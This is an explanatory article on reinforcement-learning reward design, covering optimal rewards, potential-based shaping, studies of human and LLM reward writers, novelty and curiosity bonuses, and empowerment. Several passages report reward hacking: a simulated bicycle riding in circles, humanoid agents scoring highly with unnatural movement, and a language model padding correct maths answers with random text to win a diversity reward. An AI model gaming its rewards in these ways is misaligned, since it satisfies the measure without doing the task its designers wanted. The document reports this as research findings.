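Here R is the set of candidate rewards. Agent A learns from a reward r in an environment drawn at random from a set the designer cares about, and the history h is everything that happens in the agent's life. F scores h by the designer's own standard, such as the number of meals eaten, and E is the average over environments and over chance events within each life. The agent tries to maximise r and doesn't need access to F. The designer picks the r that gives the highest average F.

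The best reward depends on the agent as well as the environments, so a faster learner or a better planner may need a different one. F scores the agent's whole life, including the early period when it is still clumsy. Because R includes rewards based directly on F, the expected score with the best reward is by definition at least as high as with the designer's own goal as the reward. The experiments are interesting for how much better the best reward does and what it rewards.

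#### Boxes with food in them

In the first experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent lived for 10,000 steps in a six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps divided the grid into four rooms. Two of the grid's four corners each held a box, and which two varied between environments. A closed box always held food. After opening a box, the agent had one step to eat the food before it escaped. The open box then closed with a probability of 0.1 at each step. F was the number of meals the agent ate.

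The researchers tried 54,000 rewards. Each assigned values between −1 and 1 based on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. The agent was hungry at every step except the one after a meal. The table compares the best reward overall with the best one that depended only on whether the agent had eaten.

| State of the agent and boxes | Best reward | Best reward for eating only |
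|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, other box not open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes, although opening a box does not itself feed the agent. With it, the agent learned to move between the two boxes and eat from both. When rewarded only for eating, it mostly stood near one box and waited for it to close. Waiting takes 10 steps on average and moving to the other box takes fewer, so moving between them produced more meals. Rewarding opening too strongly would have been counterproductive, since some of the other candidates kept both boxes open even more of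 the time but left the agent with fewer meals.

In a second version, each life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. A reward for eating gives an agent nothing to learn from during that time. The search scored rewards only by how many meals the agent ate, but the best reward still slightly favoured opening boxes, so the agent spent the first half practising and could eat as soon as the food arrived. This is the paper's clearest example of something like play emerging from the search.

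#### Worms and short-sighted planners

The other experiment was the worm hunt in three corridors, where the best reward was a mixture that mostly rewarded actions the agent had not taken recently. Sorg and colleagues repeated it over 200,000 steps and added an agent that could keep track of where it had already looked. That agent ate about 115 worms per thousand steps. The original agent, without this memory, ate almost none when rewarded only for eating and about 75 with the best mixture, so a well-chosen reward made up for most of the missing memory.

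Sorg and colleagues also varied the agent's limitation directly. In this version, the agent could see the worm from anywhere but planned only a fixed number of moves ahead, from 0 to 9. The candidates were mixtures of the same two rewards. From some positions, the worm was eight moves away. For an agent that looked eight or more moves ahead, no other reward could improve on the reward for eating. An agent that looked 0 moves ahead behaved randomly whatever its reward was. Between these extremes, the best mixture outperformed the reward for eating, sometimes by as much as planning two more moves ahead would have improved performance. They conjecture that this pattern holds generally, so an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's goal.

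The right sign for a feature's weight can be the opposite of the obvious one. In a third world, two cells in the middle of the grid formed a dark room, where the agent couldn't tell which of the two it was in. The best reward heavily penalised errors in the agent's predictions of what would happen next, though a designer who wanted a curious agent might reward them. Its weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for prediction error and 0.047 for actions the agent had seldom tried. With a reward for eating only, the agent kept going in and out of the same side of the room, expecting to come out at the other. With the best reward, it walked around the room and ate 90 worms per thousand steps instead of 14. The exact weights mattered little, since rounding them to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 worked equally well there and almost as well as possible in another world, where a fan blew the agent backwards.

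The researchers chose these features because they knew what each agent lacked. They showed that good weights exist once someone has thought of the right features, but they tested this only in worlds small enough for a computer to try thousands of combinations. Later researchers have developed more efficient ways to search.

### Adding a reward without changing the goal

Designers often want to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. (According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.) In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) uses a simulated bicycle from 1998 to introduce the problem. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding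 away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

A bonus for progress toward a goal can make avoiding the goal the best policy. For example, an agent might start in cell A, with cell B next to it and the goal one step beyond B. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the designer adds a reward of 3 for each step from A to B. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight to the goal earns 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. An agent that goes back and forth between A and B forever earns 3 on every second step, for a discounted total of 3 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 15.8.

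Ng, Harada and Russell's solution is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

(This F is the added reward, not the designer's score.) Let Φ be 3 at B and 0 at A and the goal.

| | Step from A to B | Step from B to A | Discounted total for one lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bonus | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Potential-based reward | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 2.7 + 0.9 × (−3) = 0 |

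The agent still gets 2.7 for stepping towards the goal, but it loses the full amount again when it returns, however many laps it does. If it carries on to the goal, it receives 10 − 3 = 7 for the last step, for a total of 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, which is what the goal was worth without the added reward.

This works for any route. Over T steps, the potential at each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). The final-state term approaches 0 as T grows. In tasks that end, the designer can remove it by setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode can finish. This leaves −Φ(first state), which the agent can't influence. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

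The result does not show whether a particular potential will help. The ideal potential for a state would be its true value, but a designer who knew that would have little need to train an agent. A rough estimate may be enough. In a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, since each attempted step should make about 0.8 steps of progress. The benefit can be modest in harder problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that potential-based terms barely sped up learning on a humanoid robot, although they were much less sensitive to scale than ordinary shaping rewards.

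Most novelty bonuses don't have this form. In the corridor with the one-way door, the agent kept the 0.1 it earned for each new cell, so the empty cells could outweigh the goal. A designer could restore the guarantee by making the potential 0.1 times the number of cells visited so far, and 0 at the end of the episode. This potential depends on the agent's history as well as its location, so the state has to include the visited cells. Without discounting, the agent would then lose the whole bonus on its last step, and visiting the empty cells would add nothing to its total reward.

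But a designer may not want a bonus that cancels out. Singh and colleagues cite a proof that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the agent with different estimates of value, which experience eventually overwrites. That is enough for a corridor with a fixed goal. It doesn't help the forgetful agent hunting worms, because shaping can't change which policy is best, and this agent would get stuck if it followed the policy that is best when only eating is rewarded. Some bonuses that shrink as the agent revisits a state have a different guarantee. Sorg and colleagues cite a 2009 result showing that, with one of these bonuses, the agent catches up with an ideal learner in a reasonable amount of time.

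### Trial and error in practice

Few designers solve an optimal reward problem or derive a potential. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then watched 30 people from four American research universities design rewards this way. Most were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research, studied its methods or taken a course that covered it in depth.

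Each participant had an hour to train an agent for a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The designers of the best agents received a $10 bonus.

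Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted an invalid reward, meaning that a perfect learner would have done worse with it than with a plain reward for being fed. Most of these rewards failed only in some layouts. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the rewards were valid, but with them in opposite corners only 14 were. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Each step there gives 0.3, whereas an agent that goes for food may become thirsty far from the water and then get −1 for every step on which it is hungry on the way back.

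That participant had ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned them numbers in that order. 83% of participants reasoned this way at some point, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. The plain reward would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added something to it.

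Participants also tended to fit their reward to one learning algorithm. The researchers retrained agents on three standard algorithms, using all the rewards tried by the 22 people who had tried several and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward they had tried and rejected did clearly better than their final choice on at least one algorithm. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, because it takes only one rejected reward doing better by four steps per episode on one algorithm. But some differences were much larger. With one algorithm, one participant's rejected reward kept the agent fed for about 138,000 steps over the whole of training, compared with about 1,000 for the submitted reward.

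A larger computer experiment suggests that this wasn't just due to the participants' inexperience. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for the same game by how well agents learned from them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, which means they were almost unrelated. Some change is expected, because in the optimal reward problem the best reward depends on the learner. But fitting a reward to one learner becomes a mistake when someone reuses that reward with a different algorithm or uses it to judge which algorithm is better. The researchers recommend writing one reward to define the task and another to help a particular agent learn it.

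More recent studies have tested whether designers do better with a measure of their progress. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's judgments. The person picks the better attempt in each of several pairs of attempts at a task, and the reward agrees when it gives that attempt the higher return. If there are no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so agreement on 12 pairs out of 15 gives (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. In a study of 11 practitioners choosing between ready-made rewards for the hunger and thirst game, using the score raised the rate of good choices by 41%.

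Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Nobody could train an agent between attempts, but six of them could see a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The five without the score adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. The six with the score averaged 44 adjustments, and their agents succeeded 63% of the time. The groups are tiny, and the spread of results in the first group implies that nearly all its successes came from one person's reward. Still, most of the practitioners failed to find weights that worked, even with the right features and as many attempts as they wanted.

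Language models now do much of this adjusting. They write a reward as code, then revise it based on how an agent trained on it performs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and tests 30 of their design choices, such as how much feedback to give the model. Only four clearly helped. Later revisions brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted the reward's weights and seldom changed its structure.

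Designers and language models usually stop when the score is high enough, but the same study found that a high score may not mean the agent is doing what they want. Two of the researchers watched agents that had learned to control a simulated humanoid. Of 67 agents, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the researchers judged the movement of all nine unnatural. They then wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot, and these earned about as much.

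## How is novelty turned into a reward?

The agent in the corridor received 0.1 the first time it entered each cell in an episode, and would still have done so in its thousandth episode. Most novelty bonuses instead shrink as the agent gains experience, so they need some measure of how familiar a state is. Researchers have tried a series of measures, usually replacing one because it failed in some kind of environment.

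### Counting visits

If there are only a few states, the agent can keep a count N(s) of its visits to each state s and receive

r = β / √N(s)

With a bonus of β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, the first visit earns β, the fourth earns half of that and the hundredth a tenth. Some designers use β/N instead, which shrinks much faster. Over a hundred visits, the bonuses for one state add up to about 18.6β with β/√N and 5.2β with β/N. The square root is motivated by statistics, since the typical error of an average estimated from N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

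A shrinking bonus makes the one-way door much less of a problem. With a fixed bonus of 0.1 per cell, the thirty empty cells always gave more reward than the goal. With β = 0.1 and a lifetime count, the empty corridor yields 3/√N when the agent enters each of its cells for the Nth time, and the route to the goal yields 1 + 1/√N. The two are equal at N = 4, and after that the route to the goal yields more.

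Counting stops working when states seldom repeat. A video game screen has thousands of pixels, and a ticking clock is enough to make each screen different from all the earlier ones. Every count would then be 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces counts with pseudo-counts, which come from a density model, a program that learns to assign a probability to each screen. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it and ρ′ the probability afterwards. The pseudo-count N̂ is the number of past visits that would explain this change if both probabilities were simple frequencies out of some total n̂:

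ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1), which gives N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the model's probability for a screen rises from 2/100 to 3/101 after one update on that screen, the pseudo-count is 2. The agent may never have seen that exact screen before, but it has seen enough similar ones that the screen counts as if it had appeared twice. The bonus is then β/√2.

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for these methods. In this Atari game, the player collects keys and avoids skulls and lasers in a level of 24 rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent with pseudo-counts explored 15 rooms and scored 6,600 in its best game, while agents without any special exploration method could reliably average about 2,500. The paper also reports that pseudo-counts were hard to use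 with many copies of a game running in parallel, which is how most large experiments collect their data.

### Surprise and the noisy TV

A state is novel if the agent has seldom met it, whereas an outcome is surprising if the agent predicted it badly. An unvisited cell at the end of a corridor is novel but hardly surprising if it looks like all the others. A coin landing heads is familiar, but the agent can't predict it. Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, compute novelty and surprise separately from camera images. Their novelty score is high when a network that compresses images reconstructs the current one poorly. Their surprise score is the error in predicting the next compressed image. The agent's bonus is the sum of the two scores.

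Rewarding surprise avoids the need for counts. It goes back to Schmidhuber's curious programs of the early 1990s, and a common modern version is

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is what the agent observes now, a is its action and x′ is what it observes next. The function φ reduces an observation to a list of features, and the network f predicts those features. The agent trains f as it acts, so familiar parts of the environment become predictable and stop producing reward.

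The choice of φ matters greatly. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found that predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small, irrelevant details made up most of the error. A network with random, frozen weights did surprisingly well as φ. So did inverse-dynamics features, which come from a network trained to identify which action led from one screen to the next. Details such as drifting clouds don't help identify the action, so these features should describe mainly what the agent can affect.

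However, some things remain unpredictable no matter how much the agent learns. The standard thought experiment is a television showing static. An agent rewarded for prediction errors could watch it forever, because each frame is as hard to predict as the last. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give a precise version of the problem. They measure surprise as −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, then

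average surprise = information gained about the environment + randomness of the outcome

The information term shrinks as the agent learns, but the randomness term doesn't. For example, if the agent knows that a coin is fair, each toss still has a surprise of 1 bit, all of it from randomness.

In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms and gave it a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from its starting point. With only this reward, the agent never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both random features and inverse-dynamics features, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. Inverse-dynamics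 features might have filtered out a television that changed by itself. But as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out, they offer little protection when the agent can change the channel, because its actions then affect the picture.

The researchers added the television because they hadn't seen the problem in their games, and it slowed the agents down more than it trapped them. The problem can also occur in an environment that isn't random, because predictions can keep failing when the model is too simple or the agent can't observe information it needs to make the prediction.

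### Random network distillation

Random network distillation keeps the prediction error but changes what the agent has to predict, so that the right answer is never random. It uses two neural networks. One of them, the target, starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning but are always the same for the same screen. The other network, the predictor, receives the same screen and tries to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists:

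r = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖²

where f is the target and f̂ is the predictor. The agent plays for a while, and the program then trains the predictor on the screens the agent saw. This reduces the error for those screens and for similar ones, while a screen unlike any of them still produces a large error. Neither network predicts what will happen next, so the bonus measures novelty and not surprise, even though it is a prediction error.

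Burda and colleagues first tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of a second digit, then measured its error on new examples of the second digit. The error was smaller the more examples of that digit it had trained on. The bonus depends on the predictor failing to copy the target on unfamiliar screens. A good enough predictor could learn to copy it on every possible screen, but ordinary training didn't generalise that far in this test.

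The agent learned separate value functions for the novelty bonus and the game score, because dying should affect them differently. If losing the last life also cut off future bonuses, the agent would avoid risky jumps towards unexplored rooms, so the value function for the bonus included bonuses from later games. The one for the score counted only the current game. Otherwise, the agent might have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated this forever.

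These are the average scores on Montezuma's Revenge at the end of training:

| Player | Mean score |
|---|---|
| PPO with random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 3,700 |
| PPO with the game score only | 2,497 |
| PPO with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | 400 |

This was the first method to beat the average human without watching expert play or reading the game's internal state. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. The agent that tried to predict the next screen went back and forth between two rooms, another example of the television problem. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random moments, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't tell which room it would be in next.

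Once an agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser beams. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because agents seldom survive in them for long. The bonus also did little to help with long-term planning. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To finish, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the points for opening nearer ones, which the agent rarely did.

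Other methods have since done much better on this game. Go-Explore, a 2019 method by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, averaged more than 43,000 points. It kept an archive of places it had reached and returned to promising ones before exploring further, although during exploration it relied on restoring the game to a saved position.

### Novelty within an episode

A novelty bonus that fades permanently can discourage an agent from crossing familiar ground to reach unfamiliar ground. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reader who finishes a novel and returns to the same bookshop for another. A bonus that shrinks with lifetime visit count would make the shop less attractive after every visit, even though it has new books.

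Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, deal with this by multiplying two kinds of novelty:

r = r_episode × min( max(α, 1), 5 )

The first factor, r_episode, is approximately 1/√n, where n is a pseudo-count of similar situations in the current episode. To estimate n, the agent stores every situation in a memory and adds up how closely the new one resembles its nearest neighbours. The memory starts empty in each episode, so situations from earlier episodes count as new again. The second factor, α, uses random network distillation to measure novelty over the agent's lifetime. If e is the predictor's error, with running mean μ and standard deviation σ, then α = 1 + (e − μ)/σ.

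Suppose n is 4, so r_episode is 0.5. If the predictor's error is two standard deviations above its mean, α is 3 and the bonus is 1.5. If the error is below its mean, the formula raises α to 1 and the bonus stays at 0.5. Lifetime novelty can therefore multiply the bonus by up to five but cannot reduce it.

The memory stores inverse-dynamics features rather than whole screens. To test whether this mattered, the researchers built a maze of 21 by 21 cells with no task reward, in which every piece of wall changed colour at random at every step. The agent with inverse-dynamics features explored one branch after another to its end. Agents using random network distillation, or random features in the memory, learned little more than to stay alive, because moving back and forth between two cells was enough to produce new colours. Random network distillation can therefore handle a coin toss, because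 both outcomes soon become familiar, but not an endless supply of new pictures.

Because this bonus never disappears, the agent also needs a way to stop exploring. It learns 32 policies at once in a single network, each with a different β between 0 and 0.3. The researchers judge the agent by the policy with β = 0, which ignores the bonus. In the game Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, an agent with only one exploratory policy scored −9.4 and the full version scored 19.6.

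The full version averaged 10,400 on Montezuma's Revenge, slightly less than the 11,600 scored by the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. It scored 8,400 on Pitfall!, where random network distillation had scored −3 and no earlier method had scored above zero without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features. The full version used 35 billion frames of play per game, compared with about 2 billion in most of Burda and colleagues' experiments.

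The lifetime factor didn't help in every game. When the researchers removed it from the version with a single policy, the score on Montezuma's Revenge fell from 8,700 to 3,000, but the score on Pitfall! rose from 9,400 to 15,200. The on-screen timer in Pitfall! may have made familiar rooms look new, and many of its rooms are so alike that new ones may have looked familiar. Each score is an average of only three runs, and those on Pitfall! varied widely.

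### Rewarding what the agent can learn

The best reward for exploration, in theory, is information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. For example, suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a lever always opens a door and that it never does. Pulling the lever once settles the question and gains 1 bit. Pulling it again gains nothing, and neither does tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair. The formal definition is

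r = KL( p(θ | history, new observation) ‖ p(θ | history) )

where θ describes how the environment works, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new beliefs are from the old ones. A designer can seldom calculate this, because it requires a probability for every way the environment might work.

A substitute that takes less computation is to train several prediction models and reward the agent for reaching situations where they disagree. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) uses the variance of their predictions as the reward. Suppose three models predict the chance that a coin will land heads, and begin with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The variance is 0.06. After a thousand tosses of a fair coin, all three predict about 0.5, so the variance, and therefore the reward, is close to zero. A reward equal to the squared prediction error would still be 0.25 for every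 toss. The disagreement reward should also fall to near zero for television static, once every model has learned to predict an average grey. This can take a lot of data, though, and until then the models may disagree about the noise as much as about anything else. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies disagreement to simulated driving, where an agent explores without any task reward before it learns to drive.

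Learning progress is a more direct measure. The agent receives the amount by which its predictions have improved, so static pays nothing because practice doesn't make it any easier to predict. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, as soon as the problem with prediction error became clear, but it was expensive to compute. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, offer a cheaper version:

r = (expected log error of the previous model) − (log error of the current model)

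If training has cut the error for some event from 0.8 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the error is still 0.8, the reward is 0. A second network learns how large the previous model's errors tended to be for each combination of observation and action, so the method doesn't store that model. This also makes the comparison steadier, since an old model can be right by luck about any single observation. Under simplifying assumptions, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero and otherwise at least proportional to it. This lower limit doesn't guarantee that the most informative action gets the largest reward.

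They tested seven rewards on a simulated car in a valley. The researchers divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. Five of the seven show the pattern:

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
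|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost by far the least coverage when noise was added, but without noise it covered less than disagreement and ordinary prediction error. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and the standard deviation for learning progress was 14.6 points. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 possible states, learning progress gave the best results in both noisy versions. The agent visited 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still brought up a random photograph. On Montezuma's Revenge,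 it began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

These results show progress on the noisy TV, but mostly with noise that has no pattern. A television showing a different film every day would be harder to ignore, because the model would learn something from each film, even if it had nothing to do with the agent's task. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) argues that every reward based on information has some trap like this, and that a better formula probably won't remove it. Belikov suggests limiting the agent's energy so that it doesn't have enough to stay in one place.

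Limited computation also restricts how accurately a program can estimate what it has learned. Elmoznino and colleagues considered large sequence models, which can take in new observations without retraining and so seem well suited to measuring learning progress. They proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of such a model's predictions equals information gain in every environment. The difficulty arises when one state influences the next, because an observation can then help to predict what follows without revealing anything general about how the environment works. When each outcome depends only on the latest action, as in a series of separate experiments, their estimate gets closer to the true information gain as the series gets longer.

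### What counts as new in a text?

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the usual terms apply. The state is the prompt and the text written so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of one), which is added to the text to form the new state. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example when a program checks the answer to a maths problem. A model rewarded only for correct answers tends to settle on a few ways of solving problems and stop improving, so researchers have tried adding a novelty bonus.

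Exact counts are no use for a language model's responses, because two long responses almost never match word for word and nearly every state would have a count of 1. The environment has no randomness, since adding a token to a text always gives the same result. All the unpredictability comes from the model's own choices, so the model is in much the same position as the agent with the remote control.

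Some methods measure novelty token by token. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) favours places where the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward the perplexity of a response, which measures how unlikely its tokens were under the model's own predictions. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They add a second bonus for disagreement among several estimates of value. The two bonuses together improved results by about 3 points on AIME, an American mathematics competition. But an unusual token may change only the wording, so *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) argues for comparing whole responses instead.

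Counting becomes possible again if only final answers are counted. A maths problem may have endless possible written solutions, but a model tends to reach a limited number of final answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives an answer that the model has produced N times for the same question a bonus proportional to 1/√N, so the twenty-fifth "42" gets a fifth of the bonus that the first did. Wrong answers get the bonus too, which could teach the model to write down unusual numbers. To prevent this, the method uses the bonus to train only the reasoning before the answer.

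*ExTra* (2026) compares the meanings of responses. It converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The bonus is 1 minus the similarity to the closest stored response, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a bonus of 0.1. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures how unlikely a response is according to a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The copy is frozen, so the standard for what is unusual stays the same as the model learns. Both methods give a bonus only to responses with a correct answer.

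But a response can be correct and still contain nonsense. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model trained on grade-school maths problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for responses that differed from each other. The model learned to solve the problem and then add random, irrelevant text, which made its responses very different from each other without risking the correct answer. A rule that rewards novelty only when the answer is correct wouldn't have stopped this, because the answer was correct.

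The researchers tried multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity in meaning between the response and the question, but the model added random text superficially related to the question. It didn't do this when a separate model judged the quality of the whole response, because the nonsense lowered the score.

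## How is agency turned into a reward?

A reward for agency depends on what the agent could do next, whereas most novelty bonuses fade because they depend on what it has already seen. Designers use "agency" to mean the power to bring about distinguishable outcomes. An agent has a lot of it where different actions lead to visibly different results, and none where its choice of action makes no difference. An agent watching television static gets no agency reward if it can't affect the picture, even though the static remains surprising.

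The usual measure of agency is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) traces the idea partly to psychology, including Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which holds that people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or none. Researchers hoped to find a single drive behind many different goals. For example, having money, leading a gang and staying healthy all give a person more control.

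### Control measured in bits

Empowerment builds on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, knowing the position of a working switch removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If someone has cut the wire, it removes none. For an agent in state s, the two things are its action A and the next state S′:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

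H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The mutual information is high when many next states are possible but each action has a predictable result. It also depends on how often the agent chooses each action, because an agent that always turns left never shows what its other actions could do. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the highest value that any set of action probabilities could give:

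E(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(A; S′ | s)

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information a sender can reliably send over a noisy line. Here the agent sends its choice of action, and its sensors receive the result one step later.

In a gridworld, suppose the agent can move up, down, left or right, and that moving into a wall leaves it where it is.

| Cell | Possible results of the four moves | Empowerment |
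|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Four different cells | log₂4 = 2 bits |
| Beside one wall | Three different cells, or staying put | log₂4 = 2 bits |
| Corner | Two different cells, or staying put | log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Ice | Half the time the chosen cell, otherwise one of the four at random | 0.45 bits |
| Whirlpool | One of the four cells at random, whatever the move | 0 bits |

In the corner, an agent that chose the four moves equally often would stay put half the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits. To reach the maximum of 1.58 bits, it would have to produce each of the three results a third of the time. An agent rewarded with E(s) doesn't have to behave this way. Empowerment measures potential control, so the agent gets the full reward for being in a cell with many options even if it never uses them.

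One step is often too short to measure an agent's control, since a key may change nothing until the agent reaches the door. Belikov gives a minimal example in which an agent makes two presses, choosing between two buttons each time. A screen then shows 1 if the presses differed and 0 if they didn't. Neither press has a visible effect by itself, so one-step empowerment is zero, but two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

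Designers often measure how much information a sequence of n actions conveys to the final state. If nothing is random, this is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. With four possible moves, an agent that takes two steps from open floor can end in nine cells, which gives 3.17 bits. From a corner it can end in six, which gives 2.58. The computation grows quickly with the number of steps, and ten steps already allow over a million sequences. Salge and colleagues estimated the measure by trying a sample of sequences and counting the distinct final states. They used the estimate to control agents in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft. Agents with different bodies rebuilt their surroundings in noticeably different ways. When the world contained hazards, the agents changed it to protect themselves and then to reach more of it.

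### Guessing the action from its result

In a small grid, a program can find the maximum by repeatedly adjusting the action probabilities, a procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. This needs the probability of every outcome of every action, which nobody has for a world seen through a camera. The common workaround is to train an action-guessing network, q, of the kind that supplies inverse-dynamics features. Its guesses give a lower bound on empowerment:

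E(s) ≥ I(A; S′ | s) ≥ average of [ log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the agent's probability of choosing action a in state s. If it chooses among four moves at random, −log₂ π is always 2. On open floor, a well-trained q gives the correct move a probability of 1, so the estimate is 0 + 2 = 2 bits. A half-trained q that gives it a probability of 0.5 yields only 1 bit. In the whirlpool, even a well-trained q gives the correct move a probability of only 0.25, so the estimate is 0. The agent can receive the quantity in brackets as its reward at every step.

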